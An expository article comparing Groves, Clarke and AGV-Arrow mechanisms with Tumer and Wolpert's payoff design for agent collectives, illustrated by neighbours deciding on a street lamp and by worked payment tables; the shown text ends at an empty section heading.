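# Groves and AGV-Arrow mechanisms compared with designing agents' payoffs for a global goal

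## The two design problems and the terms they use

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for group decisions when the group's members know things the rule-maker does not. For example, a town deciding whether to build a bridge needs to know what the bridge is worth to each resident, but residents may gain by misstating it. Groves mechanisms and the AGV-Arrow mechanism are two classic solutions from the 1970s. They take people's preferences as given and add payments that make it in each person's interest to report them honestly.

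Engineers face a similar problem when they design a data network. The network consists of many routers, each making its own choices, and the engineer wants high overall throughput. The engineer also writes the routers' software, and so decides what each router tries to achieve. Tumer and Wolpert's *A Survey of Collectives* treats both situations as one kind of design problem, in which the designer either assigns each agent the function it will maximise or adds incentives to goals the agents already have. An "agent" here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a payoff, whether a person or a program.

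### Agents who own their preferences

Two neighbours, Ada and Ben, live on a street that might get a lamp. Ada walks home late and values the lamp at either 2 or 6. Ben would lose sleep, which he counts as a loss of either 3 or 7. All figures are in money, the four combinations are equally likely, and each neighbour knows only their own figure. The example ignores the cost of the lamp itself.

| Ada's value | Ben's value | Sum | Better decision |
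|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | −1 | no lamp |
| 2 | −7 | −5 | no lamp |
| 6 | −3 | 3 | lamp |
| 6 | −7 | −1 | no lamp |

The council should build only at (6, −3), where the gain is 3. Since that case comes up one time in four, a council that knew both figures would produce an average gain of 0.75.

Suppose the council asks both neighbours, builds if their answers add up to more than zero, and moves no money. Ada gains from a lamp whatever her true figure is, so she says 6, and Ben loses from one whatever his is, so he says −7. Neither has to guess what the other will say. The answers always add up to −1, so the council never builds and the whole 0.75 is lost.

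The council runs a *mechanism*, a rule that turns the agents' reports or actions into a decision and payments. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, traces the idea to Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described a mechanism as a communication system in which a fixed rule maps messages to outcomes. Agent $i$'s *type*, written $\theta_i$, is its private information. Here that is its value for each possible decision, so Ada's type is 2 or 6.

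A mechanism can do more than ask agents for their types. It can include several rounds of bargaining, for example. But by the revelation principle, any outcome a designer can reach in equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone) can also be reached by asking for types and making honesty worthwhile. Given any mechanism and one of its equilibria, the designer can build a new mechanism that asks for types and then plays the equilibrium strategies on the agents' behalf. If an agent could gain by lying to the new mechanism, it could have gained by playing differently in the old one, which contradicts the equilibrium.

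Payments need a rule for how people value money. The usual assumption is *quasilinear preferences*, which *A System for Distributed Mechanisms* (2007) writes as

$$u_i = v_i(d, \theta_i) + t_i,$$

where $d$ is the decision, $v_i$ is agent $i$'s value for it and $t_i$ is the money agent $i$ receives (negative if the agent pays). A unit of money is then worth the same to everyone at any wealth. This is a strong assumption. A payment of 4 might be trivial for Ada and a day's food for Ben, and the formula has no room for the difference. Dropping it is costly, though. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites theorems by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite to the effect that, in quite general settings, the only mechanism under which honesty is always best is dictatorship, where one agent chosen in advance gets their favourite outcome.

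"Honesty is best" can be made precise in two ways. A mechanism is *dominant-strategy incentive compatible* if telling the truth is best for each agent whatever the others report. If Ada's figure is 2, saying 2 must leave her at least as well off as saying 6, whether Ben reports −3 or −7. *Bayesian incentive compatibility* is weaker, requiring only that telling the truth be best on average, given shared beliefs about the others' types and assuming the others are truthful. The council's plain question is not even Bayesian incentive compatible. If Ben answers honestly and Ada's figure is 2, she never gets a lamp by telling the truth, but saying 6 gets her a lamp half the time, for an average gain of 1.

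The weaker version gives the designer more mechanisms to choose from, but it depends on the agents' beliefs. *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (2022), a tutorial for engineers, calls the common prior assumption a key feature of the AGV mechanism. In the lamp example, this assumption means that all four combinations are equally likely and that Ada, Ben and the council all know it.

A designer may also face a *participation constraint*, the requirement that no agent expects to lose by taking part. Economists usually apply it when each agent knows its own type but not the others'. If Ben's figure is −3 and the council builds exactly when it should, he has an even chance of losing 3. If he can veto the whole scheme, he will do so unless the payments bring him at least 1.5 on average.

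### An efficient decision can still waste money

An *efficient decision* maximises the sum of the agents' values, $\sum_i v_i(d, \theta_i)$, excluding payments. An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no agent can become better off without another becoming worse off. The two are easy to confuse, and much of the comparison between Groves and AGV-Arrow depends on the distinction.

With quasilinear preferences the link is exact. The agents' utilities add up to

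$$\sum_i u_i = \sum_i v_i(d, \theta_i) + \sum_i t_i.$$

When no outsider pays money in, so that $\sum_i t_i$ is at most zero, an outcome is Pareto efficient exactly when the decision is efficient and the payments among the agents sum to zero (*budget balance*). If the decision is not efficient, switching to the efficient one raises the total, and payments can share out the increase so that everybody gains. If money leaves the group, returning it makes somebody better off at nobody's expense. If both conditions hold, no change can help one agent without hurting another, because such a change would raise the total, which is already as high as it can be.

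At (6, −3), suppose the council builds the lamp and Ada pays 4. If Ben receives the 4, Ada ends with 2 and Ben with 1. If the money goes outside the group, Ada still ends with 2 but Ben ends with −3. The decision is efficient in both cases, but the outcome is Pareto efficient only if Ben gets the money. This gap between an efficient decision and a Pareto efficient outcome is the standing weakness of Groves mechanisms. Apt, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Welfare Undominated Groves Mechanisms*, point out that these mechanisms maximize the sum of values without giving anyone a reason to lie, but that the required payments reduce the agents' total welfare.

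Whether an outcome is Pareto efficient also depends on whether payments are possible. Suppose the lamp is worth 6 to Ada and −3 to Ben. If the neighbours cannot pay each other, "no lamp" is Pareto efficient, since building it would hurt Ben. If Ada can pay Ben 4.5, building the lamp leaves each of them 1.5 better off, so "no lamp" is no longer Pareto efficient.

### Agents whose goals the designer writes

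Suppose two controllers, programmed by a designer, take the neighbours' place. One measures how useful the light would be on the pavement, and the other measures how much of it would come through a bedroom window. Each still has a reading that the other lacks. But the designer can program both to maximise the sum of the two readings, and then neither gains from a false report. If the pavement controller reads 2 and reports 6, it can change the outcome only by getting a lamp when the sum of the true readings is negative, which lowers its own payoff.

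Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, make the general point that a designer who controls the agents' whole "psychology" does not need mechanisms that elicit honesty. This holds only if the designer does control what the agents pursue. A program that a rival firm supplies, or one that acts for a human owner, is like Ada and Ben because the designer does not set its goals.

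The *world utility* $G(z)$ is the function the designer uses to score the behaviour of the whole system, where $z$ denotes the joint actions of all agents. The task may supply $G$ directly, as with throughput in a network, or the designer may construct it from utilities the agents already have, for instance by adding them up. The *private utility* $g_i(z)$ is the function that agent $i$ tries to maximise. *Payoff design* means choosing the $g_i$ so that agents who pursue them produce a high $G$. It is *automated* when a general formula or algorithm derives the $g_i$ from $G$, so that nobody has to tune them by hand for each new task.

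The obvious formula is the *team payoff*, $g_i = G$ for every agent. Tumer and Wolpert call such a payoff *factored*, meaning that when agent $i$ alone changes its action, $g_i$ rises exactly when $G$ rises, so no agent can profit at the system's expense. At a Nash equilibrium, each agent's action is a best reply to the others' actions, so in a factored system no agent can raise $G$ by changing its action alone. $G$ may still be below its maximum, however. Suppose two agents each choose left or right, and $G$ is 2 if both go left, 3 if both go right and 0 otherwise. Both going left is an equilibrium under the team payoff, although both going right gives a higher $G$.

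Tumer and Wolpert write that if nothing restricts the choice of private utilities, the team payoff is a trivial solution for a system at equilibrium. They object that real systems are not at equilibrium. Agents have to learn what works, and in a system of a thousand agents, one agent's effect on $G$ is hard to distinguish from the effects of the other 999. They define *learnability* as how strongly a private utility responds to the agent's own action compared with the actions of the others. They compare the team payoff with stock options, which tend to motivate better in a small company, where an employee can see some connection between the day's work and the share price. A *difference utility* has the form $g_i(z) = G(z) - D(z_{-i})$, where $z_{-i}$ stands for everyone's actions except agent $i$'s. It stays factored because agent $i$ cannot affect the subtracted term, and a good choice of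 $D$ removes much of the noise from the other agents' actions.

### Pareto efficiency and the world utility

Economists usually aim at Pareto efficiency, while the designer of an artificial system aims at a high $G$. Maximizing $G$ achieves both goals when $G$ is a strictly increasing function of the agents' own utilities, meaning that $G$ rises whenever one agent's utility rises and nobody's falls. If a maximum of such a $G$ were not Pareto efficient, some other outcome would make one agent better off and none worse off. That outcome would have a higher $G$, which is impossible at a maximum.

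"Strictly" matters for a world utility such as the utility of the worst-off agent, which Tumer and Wolpert mention as a possibility. If the only options give two agents utilities of (3, 3) or (3, 5), this measure scores both options equally, so a designer who relies on it could choose (3, 3) even though (3, 5) is better for one agent and no worse for the other.

The reverse does not hold. With the lamp in place, Ada and Ben end with (6, −3) if Ada pays nothing and (2, 1) if she pays Ben 4. Both outcomes are Pareto efficient. A council that counts Ben's utility double scores them 0 and 4, so it prefers the second, but Pareto efficiency does not rank them. Wolpert and Tumer make the same objection to using markets for system design. The agents' preferences and starting endowments determine which of infinitely many Pareto-efficient points a market reaches at equilibrium, and the designer's world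 utility plays no part.

Their other example is an auction in which the price climbs until one bidder remains. Say two bidders would pay up to 100 and 60. The auction stops at about 60, and the bidder who values the item more gets it. The result is Pareto efficient, but a seller whose world utility is revenue could have earned up to 40 more. Some economists require an efficient decision and treat revenue as a further goal. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) looks for the pricing rules that earn the most among efficient mechanisms, and lists spectrum sales and display advertising among their uses.

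Tumer and Wolpert go further and claim that very few world utilities have their maximum at a point that is Pareto efficient for the agents' existing preferences. This is plausible for arbitrary functions, but it does not apply to a $G$ that the designer builds from those preferences, as the council does when it adds up Ada's and Ben's values.

### Origins

Both methods have roots in or near team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed for organisations whose members have different information but one common goal. Clarke's *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (1971) dealt with people who do not share a goal. It proposed charges for a public good that remove people's usual reason to understate their demand. The Clarke (or pivotal) mechanism charges each agent the loss its presence causes the others; William Vickrey had the basic idea in 1961. Groves's *Incentives in Teams* (1973)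 started from team theory and examined how the head of a firm could get self-interested managers to behave like a team. A Groves mechanism takes the efficient decision and pays each agent the others' reported value of it, plus a term that does not depend on the agent's own report. In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, and independently Kenneth Arrow, balanced the budget by requiring only Bayesian incentive compatibility. Their mechanism, called AGV-Arrow or "expected externality", pays each agent the expected effect of its report on the others. Wolpert and Tumer's work on artificial agents dates from 1999 onward.

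Groves's paper includes the team payoff under the name profit-sharing, in which each manager gets a fixed salary plus a share of the whole firm's profit. Groves found that it gives the right incentives if the firm's head can observe the profit, and that it requires little information from the head. But he was concerned that one manager's bad decision lowers every manager's pay. Under his own scheme, each manager receives their own unit's profit plus what the head expects the other units to earn, minus a constant. A manager's pay then depends on what the other managers report, but not on their decisions.

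One of Tumer and Wolpert's difference utilities, the "wonderful life utility", subtracts from $G$ the value $G$ would have had if the agent had taken some fixed action instead. When that action amounts to the agent being absent, they describe the result as closely related to the Groves mechanism. According to *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026), the same payoff, called marginal contribution, is now widely used to train groups of learning agents.

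## A street lamp decided by a Groves mechanism

Ada and Ben exaggerated because they faced no penalty for it. A Groves mechanism keeps the council's decision rule and adds payments that make each neighbour bear the effect their report has on the other. In the simplest version, the council pays each neighbour the value the other reported for the decision. A negative payment is a charge, so if the lamp goes up despite Ben's reported loss of 3, Ada pays 3.

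To state the rule for any number of agents, let $v_i(d)$ be agent $i$'s true value for decision $d$ and $w_i(d)$ the value it reports. The mechanism picks a decision $d^*(w)$ that maximises the sum of the reported values, and pays agent $i$

$$t_i(w) = \sum_{j \neq i} w_j(d^*(w)) + h_i(w_{-i}),$$

where $w_{-i}$ stands for everyone's reports except agent $i$'s. The designer may choose any function $h_i$ that does not depend on agent $i$'s own report, and each choice gives a different Groves mechanism.

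### Why a false report never pays

Suppose the other agents have sent their reports, honest or not. Agent $i$'s payoff is its true value for the decision plus its payment:

$$v_i(d^*(w)) + \sum_{j \neq i} w_j(d^*(w)) + h_i(w_{-i}).$$

Agent $i$ cannot affect the last term. The first two terms add up to agent $i$'s true value for the decision plus the others' reported values, so the agent wants the decision that makes this total largest. The mechanism chooses the decision that maximises the sum of the reports, which equals this total if agent $i$ reports honestly. A lie either leaves the decision and the agent's payoff unchanged or leads to a decision with an equal or lower total.

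Suppose $h_i = 0$, Ben's true value for the lamp is −7, and Ada reports 6. If Ben reports honestly, the lamp is not installed and he ends with 0. If he reports −3, the lamp is installed, he receives 6 but loses 7 from having the lamp, and he ends with −1.

The proof does not use probabilities. Ben does not have to guess Ada's figure or wonder whether she is lying, and the council needs no beliefs about either of them. The proof does assume quasilinear preferences, because it adds money to values one for one, and it assumes that each agent knows their own value without the others' information. In this form, it also applies only when the goal is the sum of the values.

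Groves first proved a narrower result. In his model of a firm, managers send messages to the head and then make their own decisions. He showed that each manager does best by reporting accurately and deciding well if the others do so too, but he had to assume that the managers' observations are statistically independent. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, credits Groves and Loeb with the version above, in which agents can communicate everything they know and each does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report.

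Groves interpreted the payments as prices. In his main example, the head divides a scarce resource among several enterprises, and each enterprise's payment amounts to a charge for its share. The price per unit generally differs between enterprises. If the enterprises are all alike, they face the same price rule, which works as a quantity discount.

### The lamp under two choices of $h$

With $h_i = 0$, payments are made only at (6, −3). Ada gets a lamp worth 6 and pays 3, so she ends with 3. Ben loses 3 from the lamp and receives 6, so he also ends with 3. The council collects 3 and pays out 6, so an outsider must supply the other 3.

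Each neighbour ends up with the whole gain from the decision, as under a team payoff. With $n$ agents, this requires a subsidy of $n-1$ times the total gain, which becomes expensive in larger groups. A project worth 750 in total to a town of 1,000 residents would need a subsidy of 749,250.

The Clarke mechanism avoids the subsidy by setting

$$h_i(w_{-i}) = -\max_d \sum_{j \neq i} w_j(d).$$

Agent $i$'s payment is then the others' reported value for the chosen decision, minus the most that value could have been if the mechanism had ignored agent $i$. The payment is never positive, so the mechanism never needs outside money. It is zero if agent $i$'s report does not change the decision. Under every Groves mechanism, an agent's payoff is the total value minus a term the agent cannot affect, which is also the form of a difference utility.

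Without Ben, Ada would have her lamp. Without Ada, Ben would have a dark street. The Clarke charges follow from these two comparisons.

| Ada, Ben | Decision | Ada pays | Ben pays | Ada ends with | Ben ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, −3 | lamp | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| 6, −7 | no lamp | 0 | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| 2, −3 | no lamp | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 2, −7 | no lamp | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The council always makes the right decision, which is worth 0.75 on average. But the neighbours together pay an average of 3.25, and none of that money is returned to them. On average, this leaves them 2.5 worse off in total than if the council had never considered the lamp.

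Ben loses in all four cases, so he would veto the scheme if he could. In three of them he pays to keep the street dark, even though it was already dark, because the Clarke charge is based on a comparison between the decision and what the others would choose without him, rather than between the decision and the status quo.

### Why other honest schemes are hard to find

The council might look for a better payment rule outside the Groves family. Whether it can find one depends on which values the neighbours might have.

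Suppose Ada's value could be any number from 2 to 6 and Ben has reported −3, so the council should build the lamp when Ada's value is above 3. All reports that get her the lamp must cost her the same, since otherwise she would choose the cheapest, and the same goes for all reports that do not get her the lamp. So the only thing left to set is how much extra she pays when the lamp is built. If the extra were 3.5, an Ada who values the lamp at 3.2 would understate her value to avoid paying it, and the council would wrongly decide not to build. If it were 2.5, an Ada who values the lamp at 2.8 would overstate her value and get a lamp that does more harm than good. The extra must therefore be 3, which is what every Groves mechanism charges.

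Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved the general theorem in 1977. If agents may have any valuations, or any continuous ones, every efficient mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy is a Groves mechanism. This left open whether a designer who could rule out some valuations in advance could use any others.

Holmström showed that the designer usually would not. His theorem covers every *smoothly connected* set of valuations, meaning one in which a path of possible valuations joins any two valuations an agent might have. Along the path, the value of each decision changes smoothly, and at a bounded rate for the decisions that matter. Any set that contains every weighted average of its members qualifies, such as the set of all concave valuations or Ada's interval from 2 to 6.

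Any payment rule can take the Groves form if $h_i$ may depend on agent $i$'s own report too, since $h_i$ can be whatever is left over. Holmström has to show that $h_i$ cannot depend on that report if the rule makes honesty optimal. Let $y$ mark the position of agent $i$'s valuation along the path, and compare an agent at $y$ with one slightly further along. Each could imitate the other and get the other's decision and payment, so honesty is optimal only if neither gains by this. For a very small step, their payoffs can therefore differ only by the difference in what the same decision is worth to each of them. So the honest payoff rises along the path at the rate at which the value of the chosen decision rises with $y$. This is true both under the rule with the leftover term $h_i$ and under the plain Groves rule without it. The two payoffs rise at the same rate, so their difference, $h_i$,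 must be constant along the path.

The original street has no such path, because Ada's value is either 2 or 6, with nothing in between. The council can use this gap. Suppose it builds the lamp and has Ada pay Ben a fixed 4 when Ada reports 6 and Ben reports −3, and otherwise does nothing.

- If Ada's value is 6, honesty either gets her a lamp for 4, a gain of 2, or changes nothing.
- If her value is 2, claiming 6 might get her a lamp that costs her 4, a loss of 2.
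- If Ben's loss is 3, honesty can bring him 4, a gain of 1.
- If his loss is 7, claiming 3 might bring him 4, a net loss of 3.

So honesty is a dominant strategy for both. The decision is always efficient, the payments always balance, and neither neighbour ever ends below zero. Yet this is not a Groves mechanism, which would charge Ada 3 extra for the lamp and give Ben 6 more with the lamp than without it. Because Ada has only two possible values, any extra charge between 2 and 6 keeps her honest.

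The fixed price is no longer efficient once Ada's and Ben's values can fall in the gaps. If Ada values the lamp at 3.8 and Ben would lose 3.2, the lamp is worth building, but Ada will not pay 4 for it.

Smoothness also matters. In an example from Holmström, one agent's valuation has a kink exactly at the best decision, so even a slight overstatement lowers the agent's payoff in proportion to the size of the lie. The designer can therefore add a small bonus for higher reports without giving anyone a reason to lie, which produces another honest scheme outside the Groves family.

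Later work has generalized the theorem. Yoon (2020), in *The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains*, credits Juan Carlos Carbajal with a 2010 condition that is necessary and sufficient for Groves mechanisms to be the only ones. Yoon extends that result to decisions that recur while people's values change, as if the council reconsidered the lamp every year. The payment then reflects the others' expected value over all future years, discounted for delay, and honesty is best in each year provided the others are honest.

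### Why the payments do not balance

Outside special cases like the fixed price, then, the council must use a Groves mechanism. For the lamp, simple arithmetic shows that no choice of $h$ makes the payments balance.

Let $T$ be the money that leaves the street in a given case (negative if money comes in). With two agents, $T$ is minus the total value of the decision, minus $h_A$, which depends only on Ben's report, minus $h_B$, which depends only on Ada's. Add up $T$ for (6, −7) and (2, −3). Both neighbours' reports take each of their two values once, and the decisions are worth nothing. Now do the same for (6, −3) and (2, −7). The same four $h$ terms appear, but this time the lamp goes up once and is worth 3. Therefore

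$$T(6,-7) + T(2,-3) = T(6,-3) + T(2,-7) + 3.$$

The four amounts cannot all be zero, whatever $h$ the council chooses. If the council also refuses to subsidise the scheme, none of them is negative, so the two on the left add up to at least 3. Each case has probability 1/4, so on average at least 0.75 leaves the street. The expected gain from making the right decision is only 0.75, so without outside money, no Groves mechanism leaves Ada and Ben better off on average than never building the lamp.

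With $n$ agents, Groves payments add up to

$$(n-1)\,W(w) + \sum_i h_i(w_{-i}),$$

where $W(w)$ is the total reported value of the chosen decision. The designer can make them balance exactly when $W$ splits into pieces that each leave out at least one agent's report. With two agents, this would mean that the effect of Ada's report on the total never depends on Ben's. But the reason for asking both of them is that it does depend. Raising Ada's value from 2 to 6 adds 3 to the total if Ben's figure is −3 and nothing if it is −7.

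In *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, Laffont and Maskin (1980) turned this requirement into a condition on derivatives that a designer can check without calculating payments. They used it to show that balance is impossible for two agents whenever a small change in either report always shifts the decision. They also confirmed Groves and Loeb's finding that balance is possible for three or more agents with quadratic valuations.

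To see how the exception works, suppose three neighbours are choosing a lamp's brightness $K$, and each values it at $\theta_i K - K^2/2$. Neighbour $i$'s favourite brightness is then $\theta_i$, and the efficient choice is the average of the three favourites. The total value is

$$W = \frac{(\theta_1 + \theta_2 + \theta_3)^2}{6}.$$

Multiplying out the square gives terms like $\theta_1^2$ and $\theta_1\theta_2$, and none of them involves all three neighbours. So the council can hand each piece to someone it leaves out. One choice that works is

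$$h_i = -\frac{\theta_j^2 + \theta_k^2}{6} - \frac{2\theta_j\theta_k}{3},$$

where $j$ and $k$ are the other two. If the favourites are 1, 4 and 7, the council sets the brightness to 4, and the two neighbours at the extremes each pay 1.5 to the one in the middle. With only two neighbours, the term $\theta_1\theta_2$ involves everybody and the trick fails. Laffont and Maskin checked several other families of valuations, found no balanced Groves mechanism for any of them, and conjectured that the quadratic case is the only nontrivial exception.

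*On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism for Making Optimal Public Decisions* (Walker, 1980) showed that, for a broad class of problems, any mechanism nobody can manipulate produces Pareto inefficient outcomes virtually everywhere. *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms* (Hurwicz and Walker, 1990) extended this to any economy whose members cannot be split into groups with no possible conflict of interest between them, which covers ordinary exchange of goods as well as public goods. In such an economy, every continuous mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy produces Pareto inefficient outcomes on an *open dense* set of preferences. This means that an arbitrarily small change to any preferences can bring them to a point where the outcome is inefficient, and that the outcome is also inefficient at every point close enough to that one.

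These theorems also apply to mechanisms that don't always produce the efficient decision. In these settings, a council that insists on dominant-strategy honesty therefore cannot achieve Pareto efficiency, though it can choose whether to lose money or sometimes make the wrong decision. The AGV-Arrow mechanism avoids this problem by requiring only Bayesian incentive compatibility.

In *On the Manipulability of Efficient Exchange Rules*, Tierney (2016) requires Pareto efficiency and asks how often somebody could gain by lying. In a large class of quasilinear economies, such opportunities are dense, meaning that one always exists within a small change in preferences. For typical economies outside that class, there are efficient rules under which nobody gains from a small lie.

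The council could avoid wasting the money by giving it to Dora, who lives on another street and does not care about the lamp. If Dora counts as part of the group, the payments balance and the outcome is Pareto efficient for the three of them. This works when such a person exists and the designer cares about her as much as about the others. But Ada and Ben are still 2.5 worse off on average under the Clarke mechanism, and Dora now has an interest in what they report. At (2, −7), she could pay Ada to claim 6, which would raise Ben's charge from 2 to 6 without changing the decision.

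### Handing money back

A more practical reply is to accept that some money must leave the group and keep the amount small. Bailey and Cavallo separately proposed returning part of the Clarke payments, and Guo and Conitzer extended the method to every Groves mechanism that never needs a subsidy. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Guo, Markakis and colleagues, 2012) gives the general formula.

For each agent $i$, let $S_i$ be the smallest total the mechanism could collect over all the reports agent $i$ might make, with the others' reports held fixed. The mechanism pays agent $i$ a rebate of $S_i/n$. Agent $i$'s own report has no effect on $S_i$, so honesty is still best. The actual total collected is at least as large as every $S_i$, and therefore at least as large as their average, which equals the sum of the rebates, so the rebates never create a deficit.

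In the lamp example, the Clarke mechanism collects at least 2 whatever Ben reports, so Ada always gets back 1. If Ada reports 6, the mechanism collects at least 3, and Ben gets back 1.5. If she reports 2, it always collects 2, and he gets back 1. These refunds reduce the average outflow from 3.25 to 1.

Guo and colleagues also describe a variant that pays all of $S_i$ to one agent chosen in advance. If the council chooses Ben, Ada pays Ben 3 at (6, −3), Ben pays 3 to the outside at (6, −7), and no money moves otherwise. The average outflow is then 0.75, the lowest possible for a Groves mechanism without a subsidy.

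These rebates depend on the council knowing that Ada likes lamps and Ben does not. If Ada might also dislike the lamp, she could agree with Ben, and then the Clarke mechanism would collect nothing. Her guaranteed amount and her rebate would therefore be zero whatever Ben reported. More generally, Hervé Moulin proved in 1986 that when agents choose among finitely many costless decisions and may report any values for them, any Groves mechanism that needs no subsidy and sometimes collects less than the Clarke mechanism must collect more in other cases. Guo and colleagues found the same for a public project whose cost falls equally on everyone. If the cost shares differ, some mechanisms improve on Clarke's.

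Rebates do much better when the agents compete for one item. Suppose three airlines want a take-off slot that nobody owns, and value it at 90, 60 and 30. Under the Clarke mechanism the first airline wins and pays 60, the slot's value to the runner-up. Apt and colleagues note that the guaranteed amount for each bidder is the second-highest of the other bids. Each airline gets back a third of its guaranteed amount, which is 10 for each of the first two and 20 for the last. The rebates total 40, so the group loses only 20. In general, with $n$ bidders (at least three) the group loses $2(b_2 - b_3)/n$, where $b_2$ and $b_3$ are the second- and third-highest bids.

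By this formula, the payments fail to balance whenever the second and third bids differ, which is almost always. But with ten bidders and second and third bids of 60 and 57, the loss is only 0.6. The impossibility theorems of Walker and of Hurwicz and Walker show how common such failures are but not how large, so the losses may still be too small to matter.

Apt and colleagues also point out that giving up the efficient decision sometimes lowers payments enough that the agents gain overall. In the airline example, a mechanism could pick one of the three airlines at random, ignore its bid, run the Clarke mechanism for the other two, and give their payments to the airline left out. Honesty is still a dominant strategy, and no money leaves the group. The slot goes to the wrong airline one time in three, when the first airline is left out. On average the slot is worth 80 to the airline that gets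 it, and the group keeps all 80. The group keeps 90 minus 20, or 70, under the Clarke mechanism with rebates, and only 30 under the plain Clarke mechanism.

The same thing happens with the street lamp. Suppose Ada's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 6, and Ben's loss, independently, anywhere from 3 to 7. Always making the right decision is then worth $9/32$ on average, or about 0.28. A Groves mechanism without a subsidy loses all of it. In the cases where Ada's value and Ben's loss add up to 9, the total value of the decision averages $9/16$. Because no money comes in, $-h_A - h_B$ must be at least as large as that value in each case, so it averages at least $9/16$ over these cases. Each neighbour's figure is still evenly spread over its full range in these cases, so $-h_A - h_B$ has the same average here as over all cases. Subtracting the overall average value of $9/32$ leaves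 an average outflow of at least $9/32$.

A fixed price of 4.5, which either neighbour can refuse, does better. Some lamps worth building don't get built, but neither neighbour has a reason to lie, the budget balances, and the neighbours get three quarters of the possible gain.

### Neighbours who lie together

A dominant strategy protects against one agent lying alone. It does not protect against two agents who coordinate.

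Suppose a third neighbour, Cara, joins the street. She and Ada each value the lamp at 2, and Ben would lose 7. The total is −3, so under the Clarke mechanism with honest reports there is no lamp, and Ada and Cara end with 0. Now suppose Ada and Cara agree to claim 6 each. The reports add up to 5, so the council builds the lamp. Without Ada, the others' reports would add up to −1 and there would be no lamp, so Ada pays 1. Cara pays 1 for the same reason. Each gets a lamp worth 2 to her and ends with 1. Ben loses 7, and the council has built a lamp that the neighbours together value at −3.

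If Cara had lied alone, she would have paid 5 for a lamp worth 2 to her. Ada's lie cuts Cara's charge from 5 to 1, and Cara's lie does the same for Ada. The agreement requires some trust. Once Cara has claimed 6, Ada gets the lamp and pays 1 whether she claims 6 or her true value of 2, so she neither gains nor loses by breaking the agreement. If she breaks it, Cara ends with −3.

Laffont and Maskin proved that no choice of $h$ solves this in general. If a small change in any agent's report always shifts the decision, no smooth mechanism can be efficient, honest and proof against even one pair of agents who coordinate. They also found that an efficient and honest mechanism is proof against a coalition of everybody exactly when its payments balance. On the original street the payments don't balance, and Ada and Ben can both gain by coordinating. At (6, −7) Ben pays 6 under the Clarke mechanism.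 If Ada claims 2 instead, the decision stays the same and Ben pays only 2, so he can give her 1 and both gain at the expense of whoever receives the money.

Green and Laffont showed that as the population grows, the chance that a small coalition can gain much per member approaches zero. So small coalitions will rarely be worth forming in a large population if organising them costs anything. Large coalitions could still gain, but each member would be tempted to leave the organising to the others.

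## The same street lamp decided by the AGV-Arrow mechanism

A Groves mechanism pays Ada according to what Ben actually reports. The AGV-Arrow mechanism pays her the effect of her report on Ben, averaged over everything he might truthfully report. That amount depends only on her report, so the council can charge it to Ben without changing which report is best for him. It can likewise charge Ada the amount Ben is paid for the average effect of his report on her.

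With reports $w_i$, true values $v_i$ and the decision rule $d^*$ as before, the expected effect of agent $i$'s report on the others is

$$E_i(w_i) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j \neq i} v_j\big(d^*(w_i, v_{-i})\big)\Big],$$

where the average runs over the others' true valuations $v_{-i}$, weighted by the shared beliefs about them. Agent $i$ receives this amount minus the average of the other agents' amounts:

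$$t_i(w) = E_i(w_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} E_j(w_j).$$

If Ada reports 6, the lamp goes up half the time and Ben loses 3 when it does, so $E_{\text{Ada}}(6) = -1.5$. If she reports 2, it never goes up, so $E_{\text{Ada}}(2) = 0$. If Ben reports −3, the lamp goes up half the time and Ada gains 6 when it does, so $E_{\text{Ben}}(-3) = 3$. If he reports −7, it never goes up, so $E_{\text{Ben}}(-7) = 0$. With two agents, Ada's payment is $E_{\text{Ada}}$ minus $E_{\text{Ben}}$.

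| Ada, Ben | Decision | Ada pays Ben | Ada ends with | Ben ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, −3 | lamp | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6, −7 | no lamp | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2, −3 | no lamp | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| 2, −7 | no lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, Ada pays 3 and gets nothing because the council rewards Ben's report, not the decision. A report of −3 is worth 3 to Ada on average, so Ben earns 3 even when her value turns out to be 2.

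### Why the payments balance and honesty is best on average

The payments of all $n$ agents sum to zero whatever the agents report. Each $E_j$ appears with a plus sign in agent $j$'s own payment and with a weight of $-1/(n-1)$ in each of the other $n-1$ payments, so its contributions cancel.

Now suppose the others are honest and agent $i$ considers what to report. The subtracted term in its payment does not depend on its own report. The rest of its expected payoff is

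$$\mathbb{E}\Big[v_i\big(d^*(w_i, v_{-i})\big) + \sum_{j \neq i} v_j\big(d^*(w_i, v_{-i})\big)\Big].$$

The expression in brackets is the true total value of the decision. An honest report maximises this total for every $v_{-i}$, as it does under a Groves mechanism, so it also maximises the average. Honest reporting is therefore a Bayesian equilibrium.

The proof assumes independent types, because the council computes $E_i$ from a single set of beliefs about the others, and agent $i$ must hold those same beliefs whatever its own type. It also assumes private values, meaning that each agent's value depends only on its own type. If Ada knew something that affected what the lamp was worth to Ben, she could raise the payment she receives by reporting that he would like it.

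*Incentives and Incomplete Information* (d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, 1979) gives both proofs and explains how the mechanism relates to the Groves family. Unlike in a Groves mechanism, the term $h_i$ in AGV-Arrow can depend on the agent's own report, as long as its average over the others' types does not. Ada's $h_i$ is her payment in the table minus Ben's reported value. It is −1.5 and −1.5 when she reports 6, and −3 and 0 when she reports 2, so its average is −1.5 for either report.

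### What the neighbours gain and give up

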